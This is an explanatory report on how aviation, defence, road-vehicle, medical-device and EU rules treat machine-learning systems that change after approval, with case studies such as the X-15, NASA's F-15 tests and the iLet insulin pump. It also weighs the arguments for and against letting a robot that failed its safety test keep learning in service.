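The first issue of the standard also excludes the functions whose failure would be most serious. Aviation engineers give each function a *design assurance level*, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The draft goes no higher than level C, which corresponds to a major failure condition, so developers cannot use it if the hazard analysis gives level A or B. That alone would probably exclude a policy that controls an airliner's pitch. But for a small uncrewed aircraft, the FAA suggests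 that level D may be appropriate even for systems that could cause a loss of control.

SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. There is no status for a model that has failed but is expected to improve. A developer may release software with known problems if the problems are documented, but this exception covers only faults in a fixed version that engineers have assessed.

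The schedule has slipped too. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft in October 2026, with a target of 31 December. A report on what would have to change for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, and a full standard for it will presumably take longer.

| Aviation document | Status in late 2026 | Frozen policy trained by reinforcement learning | Learning in service |
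|---|---|---|---|
| US rules for aircraft equipment | Binding | Possible in principle, with evidence of safety | No established way to provide the evidence |
| FAA roadmap | Plan | Treated as learned AI | Research topic |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Not mentioned in EASA's summary | Not mentioned in EASA's summary |
| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Draft industry standard | Outside its scope | Excluded |

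Developers and regulators disagree more about the working method than about the goal. Christensen and colleagues describe a mismatch between machine learning, where a team repeatedly trains, tests and adjusts, and aviation standards, where each stage produces documents before the next begins. Faster offline updates could ease that conflict without letting the system learn in service. The developer would repeat the cycle on the ground and submit only the version it wants to release.

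*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, notes that it is still uncertain how to certify AI with confidence. This uncertainty applies even to systems that don't change after approval, so approval for systems that keep learning is unlikely to come soon.

### The loss of the X-15

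Konatala and colleagues trace self-learning flight control back to the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft of the 1960s. The third X-15 had a controller that adjusted its own *gain*, which is how far it moved the controls in response to a given error. Control surfaces have little effect in thin air, so the gain must be high there, but the same gain makes the aircraft overreact in thicker air. The controller raised its gain until it detected the start of a small oscillation, then lowered it.

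On 15 November 1967, this aircraft broke up during its descent and killed its pilot, Michael Adams. The problems began before the adaptive controller made its main contribution to the accident. An electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the controls and added to Adams's workload. The aircraft drifted off its heading, and Adams seems to have misread an instrument that could show two different quantities. NASA's investigators also thought he might have had vertigo. The aircraft turned sideways to its direction of travel and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

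Adams came out of the spin, but the aircraft was diving steeply into thicker air. The adaptive controller started oscillating continuously, which kept it from reducing the pitch gain as it should have. The aircraft pitched up and down more and more violently until the forces exceeded its structural limits.

The X-15's adaptive controller didn't cause the loss of heading or, as far as the investigation showed, the spin, but it may have removed a chance to recover. A controller with fixed gains might have behaved better in the dive but made the aircraft harder to fly at high altitude, so the accident doesn't show that adaptation made the X-15 less safe overall.

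The aircraft had completed 64 earlier flights with this type of controller, none of them fatal. If we treat those flights as independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate of fatal losses was about 4.6%. That bound is too low for recovery from a high-speed spin, since few of the earlier flights can have included one. The controller changed only a few numbers, using a rule its designers understood, but it still failed under a combination of conditions that earlier flights had not covered. A neural network with thousands of adjustable weights has many more ways to respond to such a combination.

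### Neural networks on an F-15

In the 2000s, NASA tested adaptive neural networks on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The networks added corrections to a conventional control law. They compared the aircraft's actual movement with what a reference model predicted, and changed their weights to reduce the difference. Pilots could switch back to the conventional controls. The software imitated faults so that engineers could test the response to damage without damaging the aircraft.

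In one test that made the aircraft less stable, the stability margins improved with the network active, and the aircraft followed the reference model more closely than without adaptation. But the weights kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred, so even these results might not have held for long.

In another test, the software imitated a jammed stabilator, one of the movable surfaces at the tail. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but the pilots also experienced a tendency towards *pilot-induced oscillation* in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other. The robot arm whose elbow overshoots after the shoulder improves shows the same pattern, but without a person in the control loop.

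These tests give some support to learning under supervision. They showed that adaptation can help a real aircraft after a sudden change, and they exposed side effects while trained pilots still had another controller available. They are weak evidence for learning in ordinary service, because an airline pilot wouldn't know which fault was coming, might not expect the controls to change, and could encounter the oscillation close to the ground.

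The F-15 faults also differ from a policy failing its first test on the machine, because the engineers started with a controller that worked and checked whether learning helped after something else broke.

### Defence

Military authorities can accept risks that a civil regulator would not, but they still need to test a changed system. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, most recently rewritten in January 2023, sets binding policy on autonomous weapons within the department. It requires realistic tests before fielding, and further verification and testing when a system changes after its initial operational test. The further tests must check that critical safety features haven't got worse and identify new ways the system can operate.

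This applies whether the change comes from a programmer or from machine learning. Suppose a patrol drone learns overnight to recognise vehicles from a new angle. Its developers have to check whether recognition improved, and also repeat the tests of when the drone holds fire, how it responds to a lost radio link and whether an operator can still stop it. If the drone learned every night, they would have to repeat these checks daily.

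The directive doesn't forbid learning under supervision before fielding. A weapon that failed its test could keep learning on a closed range, preferably without live ammunition, and then be retested. Learning in service is harder to reconcile with the directive, because a changed weapon may act before anyone has repeated the tests. A gated update, in which the drone collects data in the field but the new version takes effect only after testing, would fit much better.

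Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or place of use can require a new review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review. A waiver provides no evidence that the weapon is safe, so commanders would be accepting that uncertainty.

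The UK's rules are broader, because JSP 936 covers AI throughout defence and not only in weapons. The Ministry of Defence published the directive part in November 2024, and it binds the ministry's own organisations. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI and requires teams to manage each system's risks throughout its life. A team that wanted a system to learn in service would therefore have to include the learning in its risk assessment and keep its safety evidence up to date. This leaves more room for a case-by-case decision than the draft aviation standard does, but a failed safety test would weaken the team's case for allowing the learning.

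Neither document is a civil approval. A military drone that flies among airliners or a military truck on a public road may also have to meet other rules.

### Road vehicles

Many countries, including the UK and EU members, use *type approval* for cars. An authority approves a vehicle type, and the manufacturer then builds cars that match it. In the United States, manufacturers instead certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, so a UN rule on software has no direct force there. But a company that sells the same car in Europe still has to comply with the rule.

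UN Regulation No. 156, which is binding in the countries that apply it, requires vehicle manufacturers to run an audited system for managing software updates. Before sending out an update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extension of the approval or a new one. If the installation fails, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or reach a safe state.

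The regulation defines updates to include changes to configuration parameters. It also uses an identification number for software that matters to the approval. If two cars leave the factory with the same number and one then learns to delay braking by half a second, an inspector would still read the same number from both. The regulation was written for updates that a manufacturer prepares and sends, so it leaves some doubt about how to classify changes that a car makes to itself. But a manufacturer can hardly meet the regulation's purpose if safety-related changes bypass the checks.

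The same identification system applies to automated lane keeping under UN Regulation No. 157, which lets a car drive itself in limited conditions on suitable roads. An authority can test a particular version and check which version a car is running. The UN has also been preparing a broader regulation on automated driving systems, based on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reports from vehicles in use. Those reports are most useful if each one records which version was in use.

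ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it. It covers safety work after release, including the use of field data and further training. This supports improving a system over its lifetime, which a manufacturer can do by retraining it offline and releasing tested versions. The guidance on retraining does not authorise each car to change its own braking policy.

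The rules are much more permissive before approval. A manufacturer whose car fails a braking test can keep training the policy on a private track, where the manufacturer controls the traffic and can keep people behind barriers. Training on public roads usually needs permission under national or local rules. California, for example, has separate permits for testing and deployment, and its ordinary testing permit requires a trained driver in the vehicle.

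Practice on public roads is riskier than practice on a track, even with a safety driver, because a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers almost 14 metres in the second the driver may need to react. The manufacturer should therefore repair the known failure on the track, freeze the new policy and repeat the failed test before using public roads to look for other problems.

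## How do medical-device and European product rules allow changes agreed in advance?

In aviation, a developer who improves a system after approval needs the regulator to accept evidence for the new version. Medical regulators also allow a change plan, in which the manufacturer sets out before approval which parts of the product may change, how it will develop and test each change, and what it will do if a test fails. The regulator reviews the plan along with the product. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

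The manufacturer still has to test each new version, but it keeps the evidence in its own records instead of submitting it and waiting for a decision.

### The parts of an FDA plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and a law of December 2022 lets it approve plans for future changes to them. Its main guide for AI software is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025. The guide makes recommendations, so a manufacturer may propose a different approach. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, a manufacturer that departs from it generally can't sell the device legally.

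*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the 2025 version of the guidance, in which a plan for changes has three parts. The first lists the changes, which must be few, specific and testable, and must keep the device within its intended use. In one of the guidance's examples, software helps doctors assess skin lesions from photographs. The plan lets the manufacturer extend the software to any smartphone whose camera meets a minimum specification. Adding a thermal camera or offering the software directly to patients would need a new application.

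The second part, the protocol for making each change, covers how the manufacturer will collect data, which parts of the model it will retrain, and how it will test and install the update. The test data must stay separate from the training data. In the 2024 issue, the FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the one it would replace, which helps prevent a gradual decline through small accepted changes. The manufacturer must also check properties it did not mean to change.

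The third part assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together. Two updates may each be harmless but cause trouble in combination, for example if one makes an alarm less sensitive and the other makes it slower.

A manufacturer must follow the method in its plan as well as the list of changes. In another of the guide's examples, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The manufacturer needs a new application, even though the plan listed the change.

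### A plan with a failed check

In one of the guide's examples, software monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. The guide leaves the numbers blank, so the ones used here are invented.

| Check | Limit in the plan | Result for the new version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
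| False alarms in 1,000 quiet shifts | Significantly fewer than the original's 200 | 150 | Pass |
| Emergencies detected, out of 1,000 | At most 2 percentage points below the original's 90%, with the whole 95% interval inside the limit | 88.5% | Fail |
| Time to analyse a reading | At most 1 second | 0.4 seconds | Pass |

Both versions analysed recordings of the same 1,000 emergencies. The new one missed 40 that the original had detected and detected 25 that the original had missed, so it found 15 fewer. The 95% interval for the difference is

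−15 / 1,000 ± 1.96 × √(40 + 25 − 15² / 1,000) / 1,000 = −1.5 ± 1.6 percentage points

The measured drop of 1.5 points is within the limit, but the new version fails because the true drop could be as large as 3.1 points. With the same amount of disagreement between the two versions, it would have passed only if it detected at most about four fewer emergencies than the original.

Under the 2024 issue, the manufacturer records the failure and does not install the change, so hospitals keep the version they have. The manufacturer cannot argue that 50 fewer false alarms make up for the missed emergencies, because the plan did not provide for that trade-off. To release the new version anyway, it must apply to the FDA. Relaxing the limit from 2 points to 4 would change the plan itself, which usually needs a new application too.

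The one exception is that the manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan, for instance because a faulty file had corrupted some of the recordings. This is reasonable, but a manufacturer that searches for such faults only after failures gives itself extra chances to pass. A good plan would define beforehand what counts as an invalid test and require the same inspection for tests that pass.

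### Automatic changes and local changes

The FDA's guide also covers changes that software makes by itself, which it calls automatic changes or "continuous learning". Brown and Szewczyk confirm that the 2025 issue still includes them. The plan has to state which changes are automatic and how often they will happen, which can be anywhere from once a year or less to continuously. In-service learning is therefore possible in principle. In the 2024 issue, the FDA notes that automatic changes add complexity, suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may change, and recommends discussing such plans with it early. In all six of the guide's worked examples, however, the manufacturer retrains and tests the software before installing anything.

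Changes can also differ between hospitals or patients, in which case the plan must explain which local conditions justify a different version. In the ventilator example, the software recommends settings that a health worker enters into the machine. The manufacturer retrains the software for patients with a particular condition and installs the new version only at the sites where it applies. The health worker can still check each recommendation, but a robot's motor commands have no such check.

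Local changes are hard to test because each site has little data. Suppose a hospital using the alarm software has five emergencies a week. It would need almost four years to collect the 1,000 emergencies in the invented plan. After ten weeks it would have 50. With the same rate of disagreement, the interval for the difference would then be about 7 points either side, which is too wide to show that a local version stays within a 2-point limit.

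Manufacturers can get around this by testing the adaptation process across many sites or patients instead of testing each local version. The makers of one insulin system did this in a clinical trial.

### A device that adapts to each patient

The iLet, made by the US company Beta Bionics, is for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and software calculates every five minutes how much insulin a pump should deliver. Users enter only their body weight to start it. The software then adjusts to each person the steady background dose, the corrections for high glucose and the doses for meals.

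Users tell the device whether a breakfast, for example, is about their usual size, larger or smaller, instead of counting carbohydrates. If their glucose stays high after several breakfasts, the software gives more insulin for the next ones. Doses vary between people and from week to week, but the rules for changing them stay the same. Users can choose among a few glucose targets but cannot edit the dosing rules.

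The Bionic Pancreas Research Group published the main trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. The researchers followed 326 people aged 6 to 79 for 13 weeks, with 219 randomly assigned to the iLet and 107 to their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor. The main measure was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months. It fell from 7.9% to 7.3% in the iLet group and stayed at 7.7% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the iLet lowered HbA1c by 0.5 percentage points.

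Before the trial began, the researchers also decided, as a safety limit, that the iLet should not increase the share of time users spent at dangerously low glucose (below 54 milligrams per decilitre) by more than 1 percentage point. The measured difference was 0.0 points.

Severe episodes of low glucose, in which a person needs help from someone else, were too rare for a firm comparison between the iLet and usual treatment. The rates were 17.7 and 10.8 per 100 person-years, or about ten episodes and three respectively. If the episodes were independent, the true rate with the iLet could be anywhere from about half to six times the rate with usual treatment. The trial shows that the adaptation worked well on average, but it does not rule out an increase in the most serious harm.

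The software kept learning throughout the trial. Each participant began with settings based only on body weight, so the results cover the first days of adaptation as well as the later, more settled doses. In effect, the researchers tested 219 learning runs, much as Haigh proposes for radio systems.

In May 2023 the FDA cleared the iLet for people aged six and over through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. The clearance covers the adaptation as part of how the device works, so a larger breakfast dose next month is not a modification and needs neither a new application nor a change plan. Changing the rules by which the software adapts could need one or the other.

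### Why the iLet doesn't support learning after a failure

If users in the trial had spent 1.5 percentage points more time at dangerously low glucose, Beta Bionics could not have argued that the device would improve with more learning. It had already been learning for 13 weeks, and failing a test with learning switched on means that the learning system itself has failed.

If a robot policy was frozen during its failed test, nobody has tested any claim by its developer that learning will repair the fault. To match the evidence for the iLet, the developer would have to test the learner on many failing policies.

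The iLet's task also makes adaptation easier to control. A breakfast dose is a single number, so engineers can examine the smallest and largest values that the rules allow. They can't do this with the millions of weights in a robot's network, which have no individual meaning. The iLet's sensor shows within hours whether a dose was too large or too small, a warning that a robot rewarded only for finishing its task doesn't get.

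### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains a short version of the change plan. It applies to *high-risk* AI, which includes most AI in medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. Before selling such a system, the manufacturer must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires the manufacturer to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification".

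The same article makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change to the system or its performance does not count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements as it changes. The Act gives far less detail than the FDA about what to test or what to do after a failed check. Medical-device manufacturers must also follow the European rules on changes to medical devices, which may still require them to consult the outside body.

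Article 15 covers *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose 10% of patients in each of two groups have a disease, but the software estimates 4% for the second group. If it recommends a scan only when its estimate is above 5%, nobody in the second group gets a scan, and the software receives no data that could correct its mistake. The Act requires developers to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and to deal with any loops that remain. In this example, the hospital could scan a random 5% of the patients the software doesn't recommend for one.

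A robot can create the same kind of loop. If it wrongly learns that an aisle is impassable, it stops going there and never finds out that the aisle is clear.

These duties are not yet in effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July, and its main changes include postponing the high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

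The rules for medical devices could change again before then. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, explains that the European Commission can now limit the Act's application in certain areas where product laws already contain specific rules for AI. A manufacturer planning a learning device for 2028 can't be sure that Article 43(4) as it stands will apply to the device.

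### Learning robots and the Machinery Regulation

The Omnibus made a bigger difference for most robots. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* reports that the Omnibus moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's product list where the technical duties for high-risk AI don't apply directly. In principle, a manufacturer no longer needs a separate assessment under the AI Act. But a manufacturer also can't rely directly on Article 43(4) for permission to change a warehouse robot.

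The Commission may instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, according to Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*, written when negotiators agreed on the text in May 2026. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) writes that manufacturers may rely on standards developed for the AI Act until standards specific to AI in machinery exist, but that they must assess risks in line with current technical standards in any case.

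The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has its own rules for *self-evolving* behaviour. If a safety function uses machine learning and its behaviour can evolve, the manufacturer cannot certify it alone and an independent body must assess it. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* notes that the regulation counts software as machinery when it works as a safety component, so the rule also covers safety software sold separately.

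The regulation also limits what learning may do. The manufacturer must consider hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves as intended, and must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even during learning. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time.

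On a slippery floor, the warehouse vehicle's override had to start braking 2.8 metres from an obstacle. If the override were allowed to learn and moved that point to 1.8 metres, it would create the kind of hazard the regulation forbids. If the override is fixed and only the policy that chooses the route can learn, the policy probably isn't a safety function. The rule on independent assessment may then not apply to it, but the limits on tasks and movement still do. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to freeze the override. It is less clear whether a safety function that learned in the factory and no longer changes counts as self-evolving.

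The regulation treats a change as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it increases the risk enough to need certain new protective measures. This leaves room for planned learning, but Europe has no procedure like the FDA's that would let a robot manufacturer get a detailed change plan approved.

### Can a change plan begin from a failed test?

None of these rules allows a manufacturer to sell a product that does not yet meet the safety requirements and fix it later through agreed changes. The FDA has to conclude that the device is safe and effective, or equivalent to one already on sale, and it reviews each planned change as part of that decision. If it can't resolve its concerns about a plan, it may authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan, but it cannot authorise a plan for a device that is not yet acceptable. The AI Act's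 exception removes the need for a second assessment, so it applies only to systems that have already had a first. The Act also requires developers to test a high-risk system before sale, against measures and thresholds they set beforehand. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine must meet the safety requirements when the manufacturer first sells it.

This order makes practical sense because many of the checks in a change plan compare the changed product with the original. If the original alarm software had detected only 50% of emergencies, the 2-point rule in the invented plan would allow a version that detected slightly less than half.

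A developer could still use a change plan after a failure by finding a narrower use in which the policy passes. Suppose a delivery robot is unsafe at 2 metres per second but passes every test at 0.5. The developer could seek approval for the lower speed, with a plan to raise it in steps of 0.25, each after a set number of trials without a safety failure at a controlled site. A regulator might object that higher speeds create new hazards, which a plan shouldn't cover. But if the regulator accepted the plan, people around the robot would encounter only versions that had passed at the speed in use. Similarly, the FDA lets manufacturers use a plan to improve a device's performance for a group of patients on whom they previously had too little data.

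European rules may also help a developer gather evidence before approval. According to the European Parliament's summary of the Omnibus, real-world testing should be possible for high-risk AI in products on the part of the list that now includes machinery. The AI Act defines such testing as temporary and meant to collect data and check whether a system meets the requirements, and does not treat it as a sale or a release. This could suit supervised learning after a failed test, although it would not permit the developer to sell the robot.

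### A proposal to authorise robots by their current performance

Under a change plan, a product is approved once and keeps its approval as long as changes follow the plan. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose instead that a robot should keep its authorisation only while its recent record is good enough. They work at Wybe Labs, which also wrote the certification scheme and authorisation levels that the proposal depends on. *ARC* is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it has no legal force.

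The proposal has three layers. The first tests the AI model's response to physical dangers, the second tests the complete robot, and the third authorises one robot to do one type of task at one site. A robot may therefore work alone in a warehouse but need supervision for the same task in a care home. Autonomy levels run from A0, where a person controls the robot remotely, to A5, which has no limits and which no robot can currently obtain. The highest level a robot can obtain depends partly on how it learns.

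| Learning mode | What can change | Highest autonomy level |
|---|---|---|
| LM0 | Nothing, because the policy is frozen | A4, limited high autonomy |
| LM1 | Gated updates only | A4, limited high autonomy |
| LM2 | The robot learns on site | A3, conditional autonomy |
| LM3 | Robots learn as a fleet | A2, supervised autonomy, unless each site checks the updates |

A new authorisation is provisional. To earn full status at level A3 in a care home, a robot needs at least 400 hours of supervised work, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, correct use of its fallback procedure in at least 98% of cases, and no unresolved injury or near miss. If its record later falls below the required standard, the system suspends the authorisation and lowers it by one autonomy level without waiting for a human decision. A minor injury or near miss also suspends the authorisation. An injury that needs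 treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, ends it.

Automatic suspension improves on a certificate that stays valid while the robot changes, but it reacts mostly to things that have already gone wrong. Eide and Holt also say their thresholds are proposals without experimental support.

The required 400 hours is much too short to test the intervention limit. A rate of 0.25 per 100 hours is one intervention in 400 hours, so a robot passes with one or none. A robot whose true rate is four times the limit has a 9% chance of passing. Even with no interventions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 0.75 per 100 hours. Showing that the rate is below the limit would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention. The count also depends on the supervisors, because a tired one may intervene less often.

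The scheme's care-home example comes closer than any of the legal rules to authorising a robot after a failed test. A meal-delivery robot scores 720 for handling unfamiliar situations, below the 750 the example requires, but still receives provisional permission to work among the residents at level A2, under supervision, while it builds a record. The 750 minimum is an optional addition to the scheme, and the robot does well on its compulsory safety scores. Its policy can change only through gated updates. A robot that failed a compulsory safety minimum would not be certified for healthcare.

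The limits for learning robots are surprisingly loose. The robot in the example uses gated updates and aims for level A3. A robot that learns on site could also aim for A3, even though it can change without anyone testing the new version first, so the cap makes no difference in this case.

Eide and Holt acknowledge that they haven't yet specified how to monitor the learning modes, including the logs and version records needed to enforce the caps. They also don't say whether the 400 hours restart after an update. If a robot works 40 hours a week and learns a new policy every weekend, its 400 hours cover ten policies. The newest has run for at most 40 hours, and even with no interventions in that time, the upper bound on its intervention rate is 7.5 per 100 hours, which is 30 times the limit.

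## Is it ever justified to field a system that has failed its test so that it can learn?

Civil regulators generally don't let a developer sell a machine that has failed a safety requirement, even if the developer hopes the machine will learn to meet it. Such a rule can be too strict, and some researchers think that freezing a policy at release is the bigger mistake.

### The argument for learning in service

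A developer could argue for releasing the failed system on the grounds that the place where it will work differs from any simulator, and only experience there can close the gap. A policy frozen at release would also go out of date as conditions change. On this view, the system should start work and learn on the job if the developer can keep the harm during learning small.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, make the general case for learning in service. They criticise the usual practice of training a policy, freezing it and retraining it only when its performance drops. In their view, a system should keep learning if its task is too complex to master in training and it still receives a reliable reward signal. They give four reasons why a frozen policy falls behind: the system's own actions change its surroundings, conditions change for other reasons, the owners change the goal,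 and situations arise that training did not include.

Simulators are known to differ from reality, but it's less clear that a system has to be in service to learn what they miss. A robot also encounters friction, wear and sensor noise behind a fence, and the arm with the sticking joint can learn about its friction in an empty workshop. Conditions that depend on the public, such as children running around a delivery robot, are much harder to reproduce in a workshop.

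To show that frozen policies go out of date, Behdin and colleagues simulated a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. The policy had to swing the pendulum up and keep it upright while friction increased over 250,000 time steps. They compared a policy that kept learning throughout with copies of it that were saved every 30,000 steps and frozen. The copies eventually did as well as the learning policy when the joint didn't rust, but fell behind when it did, because they had not learned the larger forces that the stiffer joint required.

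This is a fair demonstration that frozen policies become outdated, but the pendulum could fall without hurting anyone and its reward was always correct. More frequent releases would probably narrow the gap, as would oiling the joint on a real machine.

The evidence that learning in service can work comes from two commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect programmers' reactions and release a new version about every two hours. With this method, it made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Lyft's software, which matches passengers with drivers, learned from the results of its matches and brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. Mistakes by these systems waste a moment of a programmer's time or make somebody wait for a car. Behdin and colleagues don't report that either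 system had failed a safety test.

They answer the objection that frozen policies are safer by arguing that a frozen policy either gets worse or needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. They recommend continual monitoring and a fallback policy to make "adaptation safer than stagnation". That aim is sensible for a machine that was safe when it started work, but one that has just failed its test can keep adapting in a fenced-off area without being fielded.

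Behdin and colleagues also accept that their argument depends on a reliable reward. Engineers can surround a robot vacuum cleaner with sensors in a factory, but it gets only occasional feedback in a home. Feedback about safety may be even rarer, since there may be no sensor to record that somebody had to jump out of the way.

### Systems that cannot wait

The case for learning in the field is stronger for some military systems. The electronic-warfare systems that Haigh works on, which jam an opponent's radar and radio or protect against jamming, have to learn during a mission, because an unfamiliar radar may guide a missile to an aircraft before the system has observed that radar more than once. In an interview covered in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), Haigh asks for systems that recognise when an action hasn't worked and do something else next time.

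This argument applies to surprises, and a failure already found in testing is no longer a surprise. If a jammer fails against a known radar on the test range, its engineers can work on it until the next mission. But if the aircraft has to fly tonight, the crew can take a jammer that learns, one that doesn't, or none. The jammer that learns may be the best of these options, and the crew, who bear most of the risk, also benefit from the learning.

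The same urgency rarely applies to a warehouse vehicle. According to Haigh's slides, exceptions are normal in radio systems but rare in groups of robots, where engineers can model conditions relatively well.

### The argument against

A failed test is direct evidence of danger, while improvement from further learning is only predicted. Practice has greatly improved robots' task success, but the robot experiments didn't test whether it enabled a robot to meet a safety requirement it had previously failed.

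Mathematical work on safe learning also gives a reason not to start from a failed policy. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved that a learner can keep the expected safety cost of each mission below a limit throughout training if it starts with a policy known to be strictly below that limit. The guarantee holds with a probability as high as the developer chooses. The learner uses the safe policy until it has enough data, then tries only policies that meet the limit even on a pessimistic estimate of their safety cost.

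Without a known safe policy, Liu and colleagues could prove only that the total excess cost stays below a fixed amount, however long the learning lasts. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the main part of that amount is

steps⁵ × states³ × actions / margin²

where the margin is the gap between the limit and the cost of some safe policy that exists but that the learner doesn't know. For a tiny task with 10 steps, 10 states, 4 actions and a margin of 1, this comes to 400 million, although a single mission can cost at most 10. The real excess would surely be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The total also lets missions below the limit cancel out missions above it.

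The algorithm in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) also needs a starting policy that already meets the limits. A policy that has failed its safety test doesn't qualify, but a fallback controller that keeps the machine still might, if standing still is safe.

Another objection is that bystanders haven't agreed to take part. Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, point out that even during the pandemic, societies tested vaccines before releasing them widely. They ask for similar protection when companies test risky machines in public: better informed consent, no loss of existing safeguards, and reporting of harmful events.

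Their main example is the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018. The car came with an emergency braking system, but Uber had disabled it to test its own driving software. A safety researcher thought the system might have prevented the death. The crash shows the danger of removing a working safeguard to make room for an experimental one, though it doesn't show what happens when a car changes its own policy.

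### Bragg and Habli's safety argument

In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (2018), John Bragg of the defence company MBDA and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York outline a safety case for a system that keeps learning. The system must always be in a safe configuration, changing safely to a new one, moving safely towards a fail-safe state, or already in that state. The developer has to support a claim about each of these.

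| Claim | Meaning | If the starting policy has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe configuration | The system is safe as it is now | False, unless something else prevents the failure |
| Safe reconfiguration | Learning introduces no new hazardous behaviour | Possibly true, but the old hazard can remain |
| Safe transition | The system can reach its fail-safe state without causing harm | Uncertain, because the same fault may affect the override |
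| Fail-safe state | The system is safe there, perhaps with limited functions | Possibly true, if the team has tested it separately |

Bragg and Habli leave the claim about the safe configuration undeveloped and expect verification evidence to support it. That is reasonable in an outline, but a failed test contradicts this claim, and safe reconfiguration can't make up for that failure. If a vehicle hits obstacles in 10% of missions and learning reduces this to 9%, learning may have introduced no new hazard, but the vehicle is still unsafe.

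The argument is stronger if the machine starts in its fail-safe state. The fallback controller does what work it can while the learner trains the policy on recorded data, and a new version of the policy takes control only after it has passed the test. All four claims could then be true, but the developer would no longer be letting a failed policy control the machine.

Bragg and Habli worry that strict limits could stop a system from learning what is safest. They compare such a system to a child who learns not to touch a hot surface by feeling some pain. But a robot's mistake, unlike the child's, may injure somebody else. They suggest letting the system make its mistakes in simulation. A controlled site would serve the same purpose with a smaller reality gap.

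### What the learning costs

An invented learning curve shows how many failures are at stake:

failure rate after t missions = 0.01 + 0.09 × exp(−t / 100)

The failure rate starts at 10% and falls towards 1%. Compared with a policy that fails in 1% of missions from the start, the expected number of extra failures is the area between the curve and the 1% line, 0.09 × 100 = 9. Over 1,000 missions, the learning robot fails about 19 times, while a robot that stays at 10% fails 100 times, so learning is much better than releasing the failed policy unchanged.

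But the developer could also let the robot practise at a controlled site first.

| Practice missions before release | Failure rate at release | Extra failures at the site | Extra failures in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 4.3% | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 2.2% | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| 300 | 1.4% | 8.6 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 1.1% | 8.9 | 0.1 |

The robot fails nine extra times in every case, but when it practices at the site, most of those failures happen away from the public. This assumes that the robot learns the same things at the site as it would in real use.

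Suppose instead that a third of the extra failures come from conditions that exist only in service. Practice at the site can then bring the failure rate down only to 4%. If the robot keeps learning in service at the same pace as before, it makes three more extra failures in total. A frozen version would make three extra failures in every 100 missions until the developer replaced it. If collecting data, retraining and testing took longer than 100 missions, learning in service would cause fewer failures. This is the best quantitative argument for learning in service. However, it assumes steady improvement, and real policies can get worse before they get better.

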